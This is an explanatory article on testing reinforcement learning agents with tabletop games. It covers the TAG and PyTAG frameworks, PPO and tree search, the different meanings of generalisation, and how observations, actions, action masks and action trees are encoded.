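# Generalisation across tabletop games as a test of reinforcement learning agents

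## What must an agent learn to play a modern tabletop game?

Modern tabletop games are recent designer board and card games, such as Catan (1995), in which players trade and build on an island, and Pandemic (2008), in which they work together to fight four diseases. Most of them mix chance, hidden information and more than two players. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in chess, Go and video games. Since 2020 a group at Queen Mary University of London has been building TAG, a software collection of tabletop games, and in 2023 the group proposed its Python interface, PyTAG, as a benchmark (a standard test) for learning agents. Part of the proposal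 concerns generalisation, the ability to play well in situations that did not occur in training.

### One turn of Love Letter

Love Letter, a card game for two to four players, is small enough to show all the parts of the learning problem. Each player holds one card. On a turn, the player draws a second card, plays one of the two and carries out its effect. The Guard lets a player choose an opponent and guess which card they hold. The last player left in a round wins it, or if the deck runs out, the player with the highest card does. The first player to win enough rounds wins the game.

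The *state* is the full situation: every hand, the order of the deck, the discard pile and the score. A player sees only part of it, the *observation*. *PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives its agents an observation containing the player's own hand, the number of discarded cards of each type, and the favour tokens that mark each player's won rounds. It holds no record of earlier turns, so an agent that saw an opponent's card two turns ago needs its own memory to use that information. An *action* is one complete choice, such as playing the Guard against the player on the left and guessing a Priest. The *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each action.

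After the action the game moves to a new state, partly at random because nobody knows the next card in the deck, and the agent receives a *reward*. The simplest scheme gives +1 for winning the game, −1 for losing it and nothing before the end. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present decision onwards:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ decisions from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the 2023 experiments, the learner made about 23 decisions on average in a two-player game of Love Letter against an opponent that moved at random. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win at the 23rd decision is worth $0.99^{22}$, or about 0.80, at the first. Every decision in a won game gets some of the credit, including the mistakes. The learner therefore needs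 many games to tell good guesses from lucky ones, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

### Several players, and no fixed order

The textbook setting has one agent and one environment. The agent can treat opponents who never change how they play as part of the environment, like the deck. Opponents who also learn are harder to fit into this setting because the best reply to them keeps changing.

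An agent must also cope with an irregular order of play. In Exploding Kittens, a player who draws an Exploding Kitten without a defensive card is out. A Nope card cancels what another player has just done, and a second Nope cancels the first, so after any move, any remaining player may make the next decision.

*PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024) uses a turn-order function $T(i \mid s)$ to pick the player $i$ who must decide in state $s$. That player receives an observation $o$ and an *action mask* $m$, a list of ones and zeros marking which actions are legal, and returns an action $a$. The game moves to a new state $s'$, and the function picks the next player $i'$, who receives a new observation, a new mask and a reward. If a player gains or loses points during somebody else's turn, that player receives the reward at their own next decision or at the end of the game.

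The paper slightly overstates its case in presenting this as a departure from the standard formalisms, which it describes as assuming either strict turns or simultaneous moves. The usual definition of an extensive-form game, the game tree found in economics textbooks, already assigns a player to each point in the tree and lets players move in any order. The practical obstacle was training software, which normally runs many copies of a game in parallel and requires the learner to take the same number of steps in each.

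### Learning a policy, or searching for a move

All the PyTAG experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning method with two parts. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates the return to expect from the current position. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, the difference (the *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$) is positive, and training makes that action more likely; when it turns out worse, less likely. The danger is that one lucky batch of games drags the policy a long way in a bad direction. PPO guards against this by maximising a clipped objective, which *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), a study that also trains PPO agents on games, sets out in essentially this form:

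$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy, with parameters $\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action is 20% more likely than it was, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective, so each update stays small.

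The main alternative to adjusting the policy directly, as PPO does, is to learn the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. Balla and colleagues preferred PPO because policy methods cope better with large sets of actions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) gives this choice some support. PPO beat several value-based methods at Big 2, a card game with hidden hands, when all had equal computing budgets. The paper also notes that a value-based method had done very well at DouDizhu, a similar game, so PPO is probably not always the better choice.

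An agent also needs an opponent, and in *self-play* it trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Training against one fixed opponent may teach it only that opponent's weaknesses, and strong opponents that search before each move slow training down. In the 2024 experiments, the learner played against a pool of its last ten saved versions, with an even chance of drawing the latest. Self-play is not guaranteed to produce a good policy, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its win rate is also a poor measure of skill, because two near-identical players each win about half their games whether they are good or bad. Researchers therefore measure progress against outside opponents.

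In TAG those opponents are mostly search programs, which need no training. They rely on a *forward model*, a program that returns the next state for a given state and action. The simplest, one-step look-ahead (OSLA), tries each legal action in the forward model and takes the one with the best resulting score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks further. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

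1. Walk down the tree of positions examined so far, favouring promising moves, to a position with an untried move.
2. Add one new position to the tree.
3. Play on at random from there, to the end of the game or to a set depth.
4. Evaluate the result and pass the value back up to every position on the path.

It then plays the move it has visited most. In *TAG*, Gaina, Balla and colleagues (2020) dropped the random play from their version after finding that the agent did better without it.

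When some cards are hidden, an agent that searches from the true game state is in effect looking at its opponents' hands. Information-set MCTS (ISMCTS) avoids this by re-dealing the unseen cards in ways that fit what the player knows, and combining what it learns across many such deals. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) uses ISMCTS for its TAG experiments. The random numbers for the imagined deals come from a separate source, so an agent's search cannot change the real cards to come.

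A search agent needs the forward model at every move, and outside games such a model may not exist. A trained policy needs only the observation and the mask to choose a move, but it must learn during training what a search agent would work out during play.

### TAG and PyTAG

Raluca Gaina and colleagues at Queen Mary and Jaume I University released TAG, a Java framework for tabletop games, in 2020. Each game consists mainly of a game state, which stores the cards, boards and counters, and a forward model, which sets up the game, lists the legal actions and applies the rules. Because all games share this structure, the same search agent can play any of them. Most of the original games could process over a million moves per second.

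The 2020 release of the Tabletop Games Framework (TAG) had seven games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Love Letter, Uno, Virus!, Exploding Kittens, Colt Express and Pandemic. Sources differ on the current number. The code repository's readme gives the number as seven but lists eighteen. In May 2024 the project's website, the Games AI Research Group's *Welcome to the Tabletop Games framework!*, listed 25, with three more in progress. Perez-Liebana's project page, *Tabletop Games Framework (TAG)*, gives the number in 2026 as "dozens". Nguyen and Perez-Liebana (2026), in *Game-Agnostic Value Functions through Automatic JSON Feature Extraction*, use TAG's implementation of Sea Salt and Paper, a 2022 card game that is not on the 2024 list, so a safe figure is 26 or more. Not all the games are modern. Of the 25 on the website, fifteen date from 1995 or later, and the others include Blackjack, Hearts and Connect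 4.

Far fewer games are open to learning agents. PyTAG, which appeared in 2023, connects TAG to Python, the language of most machine-learning software, and lets the two programs share memory so that passing data between them takes little time. A game becomes available only when somebody writes two Java functions for it, one that turns its state into an observation and one that matches its legal actions to a fixed list. According to the PyTAG readme, contributors then need to rebuild the TAG package. The 2023 paper covers agents trained on five games. By 2024 the interface supported eight, and Balla and colleagues reported results for seven: Tic-Tac-Toe, Diamant, Love Letter, Exploding Kittens, Stratego, Sushi Go! and Dots and Boxes.

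Three of those seven (Tic-Tac-Toe, Stratego and Dots and Boxes) are older than the modern genre, and none of the seven is cooperative. They also don't include Catan, Pandemic or Terraforming Mars, which the papers use as examples of why the genre is hard. The argument for the benchmark is based on the whole collection, but the evidence from trained agents comes from its simpler games.

### What sets these games apart

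Chess and Go have two players, no chance and nothing hidden. The Atari video games are another standard test for learning agents. OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games for AI research, classes them in its catalogue, *Available games*, as single-player games with perfect information, most of them with some randomness. Their actions are the fixed buttons of a controller, whereas a player in one of TAG's games may have only two choices in some states and, as Balla and colleagues noted in 2023, up to millions in others.

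*Design and Implementation of TAG* (Gaina, Balla and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of each original game a player cannot see, averaged over games between random players. The table lists some of these figures alongside the rules.

| Game | Players | Components hidden from the player on turn | Order of play | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2 | 0% | Strict alternation | First to complete a line |
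| Love Letter | 2–4 | 63.0% | In turn | First to win enough rounds |
| Uno | 2–10 | 92.3% | Some cards reverse it | First to enough points over several rounds |
| Exploding Kittens | 2–5 | 84.5% | Others may interrupt | Last player left |
| Colt Express | 2–6 | 87.7% | Everyone plans, then the cards take effect | Most money |
| Pandemic | 2–4 | 65.0% | Event cards at any time | Everyone or no one |

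A high share of hidden components does not by itself make a game deep. Uno has the highest share in the table, yet in the 2020 tests MCTS played it no better than an agent choosing at random.

A subtler difficulty is that the visible score can mislead an agent. In Dominion, players buy cards to build a deck, and the cards that count as points at the end are of little use early on, when money matters more. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana took an agent that looks one step ahead and replaced the score with a learned estimate of who was winning. This agent won nearly all its four-player games of Dominion against agents that followed the score. In Dots and Boxes and Sea Salt and Paper, the learned estimate did worse than the plain score, so ignoring the score is not a good rule for every game.

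Some games also require cooperation. In Pandemic all players win or lose together, and a good plan may need several of them to prepare a cure over many turns. Gaina and colleagues tested each of their four sample methods with a team of four identical agents, and no team won any of its 100 games. Other games mix cooperation and competition. In The Resistance, players belong to secret teams and must work out who is on their side.

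### The claim about generalisation

Tabletop games use shuffled decks, dice rolls, randomly built boards and player choices during setup, mainly to make people want to play again. Each game therefore starts from a different state, and further shuffles and rolls make games diverge as they go on. An agent will rarely meet the same state twice, so it cannot rely on memorised responses and has to learn something that carries over to states it has never seen. On these grounds, Balla and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "PyTAG can serve as a benchmark for generalisation".

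The reasoning is sound for a game with a large shuffled deck, but not for the whole collection, since Tic-Tac-Toe and Dots and Boxes begin from the same empty grid every time. The paper's experiments did not test the claim either, because the win rates come from the last 100 games of training, against the opponent the agent was training against.

The claim also concerns only variety within one game. In 2020, Gaina and colleagues had raised the wider possibility that an agent might learn a new game faster by drawing on games it already knows, much as people do, because tabletop games reuse one another's mechanics in different forms. That would take much more than coping with a new shuffle, since a policy that handles every deal of Love Letter has learned nothing about trading in Catan.

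## What does it mean to generalise across games?

Coping with a new shuffle and picking up a new game are only two of the achievements that researchers call generalisation. At least six are worth keeping apart, because an agent can manage one and fail at another. Three of them concern a single game. An agent that has learned Love Letter might:

- play well after deals that did not come up in training (*new starting states*);
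- beat people or programs it has never played against (*new opponents*);
- go on playing well when somebody changes a rule or adds a card (*variants*).

The other three concern a collection of games:

- One learning method produces a good player of every game, but each game needs its own training run and its own network (*one algorithm, retrained*).
- A single network, with one set of weights, plays all the games in its training (*one network*).
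- An agent plays a game that it has never practised (*unseen game*).

Unlike the other five claims, the claim about a retrained algorithm concerns the learning method rather than a trained agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), gives DreamerV3 as an example. It handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it learns a separate policy for each, so no agent carries a skill from one task to another.

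The six aren't ordered by difficulty either. A new mode of a familiar game can drastically change its rules, as Luo and colleagues note, while two games with different titles may have the same controls and aims.

### The generalisation gap

Researchers usually measure generalisation by comparing an agent's performance in training with its performance on something new. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this measure in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where "zero-shot" means the agent gets no further training before the test. They call whatever stays fixed during one game but can differ between games the *context*, written $c$. In Love Letter, the context could be the seed of the opening shuffle. Dice rolls during play don't count as context, because in most real settings nobody controls them.

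Let $R(\pi, c)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in context $c$. If training draws contexts from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ and the test draws them from $p_{\text{test}}$, the gap is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[R(\pi, c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

The same formula serves for new starting states, new opponents and variants, depending on what $c$ stands for. (Kirk and colleagues leave opponents out of their survey, but they accept that the mathematics could treat other players as part of the environment.)

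Whole games are harder to fit in. The formula assumes that the set of possible actions is the same in every context, so it covers Love Letter with many different decks but not Love Letter and Stratego together, unless somebody first puts both into a common format. The returns must also be on a common scale, since a point in Sushi Go! is not worth the same as a point in Diamant. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. They rescaled each game's return so that it fell roughly between 0 and 1:

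$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Win rate can serve as a common scale for tabletop games if comparisons account for the number of players. Winning 30% of games is poor against one equal opponent but better than average against three.

Even an unskilled agent can have a small gap. An agent that moves at random plays as badly on new deals as on old ones, so its gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between two agents with similar scores.

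### Passing one test and failing another

A game with a pile of stones shows how far apart the results can be. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player can win by always leaving the opponent a multiple of four. Suppose an agent always moves first, trains on piles of 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 stones, and learns this method. It wins every training game and also wins from new piles of 13, 14, 15, 17, 18 and 19, even against a perfect opponent. Its win-rate gap for new starting states is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

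In a variant with the goal reversed, whoever takes the last stone loses. The observation is still the size of the pile, and the three actions are the same. From 13 stones, the agent takes one and leaves 12. A perfect opponent takes three and leaves 9, the agent again takes one, and this repeats until the opponent leaves a single stone, which the agent has to take. The agent loses from all six new piles in this way, and its gap for the variant is 1 − 0 = 1.

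The agent's play explains only part of that gap. Under the reversed goal, whoever starts from 13 or 17 stones loses to a perfect opponent, so even a perfect agent would win only four of the six games and show a gap of one third. A policy that sees only the pile also cannot play both versions perfectly, because the winning move from 14 stones is to take two in one version and one in the other. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a similar result that, for some families of environments, an agent cannot always find the best policy for a new environment without practising in it.

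A trained agent's results can also depend on its opponent, even when the game stays the same. In the PyTAG experiments, which Balla and colleagues reported in 2024, agents trained against a random player or one-step look-ahead (OSLA) won at least 96% of their Tic-Tac-Toe games against the opponent they had trained against. Their policies did not carry over to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), whereas an agent trained by self-play drew about 90% of its games against MCTS.

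The evidence on variants comes mostly from Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games' memory to create more than 200 variants, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from that paddle instead of watching the ball. In one variant, the computer's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, but agents that rely on the computer's paddle do worse.

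Each of 15 games had one variant, and the best of the standard agents lost more than half its performance on ten of them. About 130 people without special gaming experience took the same test after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and on average they did better on the variant in 13 of the games. The contrast is real but probably overstated, because Blüml and colleagues chose variants on which most agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to cope. The people also had 15 minutes with each variant and could learn as they played, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

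The Pong variant also shows that the six categories depend on what we count as part of the environment. We could classify the lazy paddle as a rule change or, if we treat the paddle as a player, as a new opponent.

### What seven benchmarks test

The best-known game collections differ in which of the six achievements they measure. In the table, "usual test" means what researchers measure when they follow the standard procedure.

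| Benchmark | Usual test | Also possible | Place today |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | Unseen game, with its rules supplied | New opponents | History |
| Arcade Learning Environment | One algorithm, retrained | Variants; one network; unseen game | Old, still in wide use |
| General Video Game AI | Unseen game | New starting states | History |
| Procgen | New starting states; one algorithm, retrained | One network | A main benchmark for generalisation |
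| OpenSpiel | No set test | New opponents; one algorithm, retrained | Library of games and algorithms |
| Ludii | No set test | Variants; one algorithm, retrained; one network; unseen game | Library of games |
| PyTAG | One algorithm, retrained; new opponents | New starting states; variants | Small research benchmark |

In General Game Playing, which dates from 2005, a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and has to play without further help from its developers. General Video Game AI applied a similar idea to simple arcade games. Luo and colleagues discuss both as cases in which the solver stays the same while the game changes. In both, the solver is given the rules or a forward model, which helps it a great deal. ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test of unseen games, gives no instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing.

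The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games released in 2013, is the oldest of the seven still in heavy use. Its standard procedure trains and tests an agent on the same game, which begins in much the same way each time. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues still called it the most widely used benchmark of its kind, although learning agents had already beaten human scores on all its games. Luo and colleagues describe a new use from 2026, in which models that process both images and text play 20 Atari games in 30-second stretches. Agents trained with PPO still came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

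Procgen was a response to Atari's repetitiveness. A program generates its levels from seeds, so researchers can hold some back for testing. The standard procedure trains a separate agent for each game on 500 levels (200 in the easier setting), then tests it on the full range of levels. Agents did much worse on the full range unless they had trained on thousands of levels. A public competition followed in 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), written by its organisers, describes it as the first to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for controlling the heating and ventilation of buildings, still lists Procgen among the main benchmarks for generalisation.

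OpenSpiel and Ludii are collections of games with no single official test, so what a study measures depends on its design. Ludii describes games in its own compact language, and many come with several board sizes or rule sets, which makes variants easy to produce.

PyTAG usually shuffles or sets up each game afresh in both training and testing, without reserving any deals for testing. Cobbe and colleagues also trained and tested on the full range of levels in Procgen, but they did this to measure how fast agents learn. They measured generalisation only with a limited training set. By that standard, the published PyTAG results don't measure generalisation to new starting states, although the software would need little change to do so. The 2024 experiments do test generalisation to new opponents, because the self-play agents never trained against the programs they faced in evaluation.

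### Do more varied games make a stronger test?

Another argument for tabletop games is that the form of their inputs and actions varies from game to game. Atari games all share a screen and a joystick. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, could therefore use inputs and outputs of the same shape for 57 Atari games. For Go, chess and shogi, people had to design the shapes by hand for each game. Procgen is as uniform as Atari, since every game provides a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. On this argument, a uniform format leaves out part of the problem, because an agent never has to work out what kind of information it is getting or what kinds of action it can take.

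PyTAG's games vary more. The network chooses among three actions in Diamant, 20 in Sushi Go!, 43 in Exploding Kittens, 68 in Love Letter and 4,400 in Stratego. The observation is a list of nine numbers in Tic-Tac-Toe, while in Stratego it is a stack of 27 grids, one for each type of piece on each side.

But the format of a game can vary independently of how it should be played. The two versions of the stone game have identical observations and actions, yet a policy that is perfect for one loses every test game of the other. The Pong agents also failed without any change to the screen or the joystick. Conversely, a benchmark could present Tic-Tac-Toe as a picture in one test and as nine numbers in another, and good play would be the same despite the different observation spaces. Different formats therefore test an extra ability, but a benchmark that has them is not automatically harder than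 one that doesn't.

More importantly, no network in the PyTAG experiments has to handle this variety, because Balla and colleagues build and train a new one for each game, with the right number of inputs and outputs. The experiments are a reasonably good test of whether PPO works on many games. In 2024 the group tuned PPO's settings on Tic-Tac-Toe and Diamant and then used the same settings for the other five games, which makes those five a fair check on the settings. The results ranged from winning most games against MCTS to winning none. Some choices still depended on the game, such as the different type of network used to suit Stratego's grid.

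The people who write each game's encoding (its observation and its list of actions) do part of the generalising themselves, because they draw on their own understanding of the game. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, the ability to handle situations new to the program, from *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations new to both the program and its developers. Under the second definition, a program gets no credit for knowledge its developers built in. A PyTAG agent can show only system-centric generalisation, because its developers have studied each game before training begins.

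The results for Dots and Boxes suggest how much the encoding may matter. Players draw lines between dots on a grid and score by completing boxes. The agent received a list of 82 edges and who had drawn each, but not which edges enclose the same box, which a person can see at a glance. It lost every game to both OSLA and MCTS. Balla and colleagues named the missing spatial information as one likely cause, along with the large number of actions and the strength of the opponents. They did not try a second encoding, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to PPO and how much to the encoding. Similarly, when an agent does well with a carefully designed input, some of its success may be due to the input rather than the learning algorithm.

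Adding more games of the same kind would not remove this problem. Chollet argues that a broad set of tasks still measures particular skills if developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Testing on games the developers had never seen would meet that objection, as General Video Game AI tried to do, but only if nobody had to write the encodings by hand after the games were revealed.

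It would also help to change one thing at a time. If a network trained on Love Letter failed at Stratego, the cause could be the board, the actions, the goal or the length of the game. Taboga and colleagues faced the same difficulty with buildings, where the controller has two settings to adjust in a house and 36 in a medium-sized office. They run separate tests for changes to the goal, the building and the set of controls, and for a wholly different type of building. PyTAG has no equivalent tests, but a tabletop version could, for example, change the target score and keep the other rules, or remove one type of card.

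Ludii, which already held more than 500 games in 2021, partly removes the need for hand-written encodings. It represents all its games internally in the same way, so Soemers and colleagues could write a single set of functions that works out the inputs and outputs for any game in the collection, without anyone having to study that game. The functions still depend on a thorough human understanding of Ludii itself. The automatic numbering of actions is also only approximate, so in some games two different moves can share one output.

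## How can one learning method handle such different observations and actions?

PPO's update rule is the same in every game because it needs only the chosen action's probability and advantage, whether the action was playing a Guard in Love Letter or moving a scout in Stratego. But each game needs its own network, with inputs and outputs that match that game's encoding, which uses a fixed-length list of numbers for the observation and another fixed list for the actions.

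The lists are fixed because of how an ordinary network computes. It passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which calculates

$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the list of incoming numbers, $y$ the list of outgoing numbers, $W$ a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. Training changes the entries of $W$ and $b$, but not how many there are. $W$ has one column for each incoming number and one row for each outgoing number. If a player draws a sixth card and the network has columns for only five, there is nowhere to put it.

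### Cards, hexagons and tiles

Cards are easy to represent when a game has few types. A hand in Exploding Kittens can be any size, but PyTAG's observation has one counter for each card type, so its length never changes. Counters work less well for Dominion and Terraforming Mars, which have many unique cards, some with complicated rules, because a counter records that a player holds a card but not what the card does.

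Another solution is to reserve a fixed number of places and leave the spare ones empty. Vikram P, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro*, did this for a computer card game in which players make poker hands and buy "jokers" that change the scoring. They cut their simulator's description of the game from about 20,000 numbers to 1,449, with places for ten cards in hand and eight jokers. Balatro allows more of both, so the agent can never learn a strategy that needs a ninth joker.

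Hexagonal maps cause a different problem for convolutional networks, which work well on pictures and square boards. These networks process each cell together with its eight neighbours, but a hexagon has only six. Programmers can pack hexagons into a square grid, but the network then has to learn that two of the eight neighbours don't count. Soemers and colleagues needed a method for boards of any shape in Ludii, so they sort the horizontal and vertical coordinates of all the spaces and give each distinct value its own column or row. Spaces at horizontal positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 end up in columns 1, 2 and 3, which keeps the grid small but loses the wide gap between 0.2 and 0.9. Pieces off the board go in extra columns. Shogi's 9-by-9 board becomes a 12-by-9 grid, with two columns for captured pieces and an empty one to separate them from the board.

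In Carcassonne, players build the board from tiles as they play, so nobody knows its shape in advance. The basic game has 72 tiles. A grid centred on the first tile would need 143 by 143 cells, over 20,000, to fit all the tiles in a single line in any direction. A smaller grid would fit nearly every real game, but it could cut off part of an unusual one.

PyTAG can pass an observation to Python in two ways. The first is a numerical vector, for which a programmer decides in Java which numbers to include and in what order. The second is a JSON object, which is structured text with named fields, such as one for a player's hand that lists the cards in it. According to Balla and colleagues, the vector is simpler and faster but too limiting for games like Catan and Terraforming Mars. They say JSON is more flexible, but its extra conversions may slow training.

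JSON can hold a hand of any size, and it lets researchers try several encodings without changing the Java code. However, they still have to convert it into a list of fixed length for an ordinary network, though a language model can read the text directly. Balla and colleagues used numerical observations for all seven games in their experiments.

### How many actions does a game have?

*PlayTrain* (2026) is a framework for training agents on small video games written by language models. It fixes eight default actions before anyone generates a game, so one agent can train on all the games. Tabletop games can't share a list of actions so easily. The table shows how many possible actions Balla and colleagues counted in each of seven games, and the resources needed for an output layer with one output per action.

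| Game | Possible actions | A typical action | Parameters in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant | 3 | Stay in the cave | 195 |
| Tic Tac Toe | 9 | Mark a cell | 585 |
| Sushi Go! | 20 | Play a card | 1,300 |
| Exploding Kittens | 43 | Draw a card or react to one | 2,795 |
| Love Letter | 68 | Play a card at a chosen player | 4,420 |
| Dots and Boxes | 82 | Draw a line | 5,330 |
| Stratego | 4,400 | Move a piece | 286,000 |

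The last column assumes that 64 hidden units feed the output layer. Each output then needs 64 weights and one constant, so $A$ actions need $65A$ parameters. Even the 286,000 parameters needed for 4,400 actions are not many for a modern computer. It is harder for the agent to learn which of those actions are good, since it will try many of them only rarely.

Love Letter has only 8 types of card, and PyTAG starts with one basic action for each. The other actions come from choices that the cards require. In a four-player game, a player with a Guard chooses one of three opponents and guesses one of seven card types (the rules forbid guessing another Guard), so this one card allows 21 plays.

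Combinations like these are why some states in TAG can offer millions of actions. For example, if a rule let a player keep any selection from 20 cards, there would be $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, selections.

The same game can also have a different number of actions depending on the encoding. In the puzzle studied in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026), a player puts pieces into one of four buckets. If each action specifies one of the 36 board positions and a bucket, there are 144 actions. If each action specifies one of the nine pieces and a bucket, there are 36.

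The way a designer lists actions can change how an untrained agent plays. *CoToan* (2026) describes a board game in which players capture pieces by arithmetic, and several sums may justify the same capture. Suppose a player has two ordinary moves and one capture that three sums would justify. If each sum counts as a separate action, a player choosing at random captures three times in five instead of one in three. To avoid this, *CoToan* identifies a move only by where it starts and ends. Random players are a standard opponent in this field, so counting the same move more than once could change benchmark results.

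### Action masks

Most actions on such a list are illegal at any moment. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026) describes a benchmark based on the card game Magic: The Gathering with 478 actions, of which typically 2 to 15 are legal.

A policy network first produces a score for every action, known as a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $l_a$ into probabilities, and the mask $m_a$ (1 if legal, 0 if not) removes the illegal actions:

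$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{l_b}}$$

In practice, programs get the same result by replacing each illegal action's logit with a very large negative number before applying softmax. The example below uses invented logits for a Diamant player who is still in the cave. The third action is available only to players who have gone back to camp.

| | Stay in the cave | Return to camp | Wait at camp |
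|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability without a mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit after masking | 2 | 1 | −100,000,000 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

Without the mask, the agent would choose an illegal action two times in three. The mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the legal actions, so staying is still about 2.7 times as likely as returning.

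The 2023 PyTAG paper by Balla and colleagues gives the wrong replacement number for agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value. It gives 1e-8, which is 0.00000001, but the replacement has to be lower than any value a legal action could have. If a losing agent values its two legal actions at −0.4 and −0.7, an illegal action at 0.00000001 has the highest value, so the agent chooses it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses −1 × 10⁸, the number in the table above.

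For logits, the paper recommends "a small negative value", which could mislead in the same way. If the legal actions had logits of −1 and −2 and the illegal action's logit were set to −0.00000001, the illegal action would still have a probability of 0.67. Both are probably mistakes in the text rather than in the software, since the paper states that masked actions end up with zero probability.

Masking also changes what the agent learns. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equal logits, in which the agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the policy gradient is 0.75 for the first logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If the third action is illegal and masked, the gradient is 0.67 for the first logit, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third, so the illegal action's logit doesn't change. They also prove that this is a correct policy gradient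 for the masked policy, so masking doesn't undermine the theory behind methods like PPO.

The older alternative is to let the agent try illegal actions and give it a negative reward each time. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls this approach fundamentally flawed because it mixes a fixed fact (the action is not allowed) with a noisy signal about which actions are good.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a second reason why training without masks goes badly. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an agent can go down a level only when it stands on a staircase. The action is useless everywhere else, so training makes it less likely. Because the network uses the same weights everywhere, the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent has not reached yet. Its probability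 there fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. Agents trained without masks eventually recovered and scored 43.9, close to the 45.6 scored by agents trained with masks, so in this game masks affected the speed of learning more than the final score.

In Huang and Ontañón's earlier tests, masks mattered much more. Their agents gathered resources in a small strategy game on maps of four sizes. Agents with masks averaged 40 points on every map. Agents with penalties could match this on the smallest map, but on the three larger maps they averaged at most 1 point.

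The two studies got different results when the mask was removed after training. The scores of Zabounidis and colleagues' agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9, while Huang and Ontañón's agents got worse but still scored between 17 and 34. One likely reason is that Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and target, so their agents still had to learn some of the rules themselves. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network to predict which actions were legal, and an agent that used these predictions in place of the true mask scored 43.2.

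Tabletop software always has a list of the legal moves, so agents in TAG never have to play without a mask. The results still matter for generalisation, because a masked agent may have learned very little about what is legal. If a variant forbids a move, the agent stops playing it at once because the mask has changed, which doesn't show that it has learned the new rule.

### Action trees

A mask blocks illegal actions but doesn't shorten the full list of actions. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (Bamford and Ovalle, 2021) shortens it by splitting each action into a series of choices arranged as a tree. In Love Letter, the player could choose a card first, then a target, then a guess. A complete path from the root to a leaf is one action. Each choice determines the mask for the next, so a player who picks the Handmaid, which has no target, isn't offered one.

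If $c_k$ is the $k$-th part of the action and $m_k$ the mask that applies after the earlier choices, the probability of the whole action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid m_k, s)$$

The network needs outputs for each part of an action but not for every combination of parts. With 8 cards, up to 4 targets and 8 guesses, Love Letter would need 20 outputs instead of 68.

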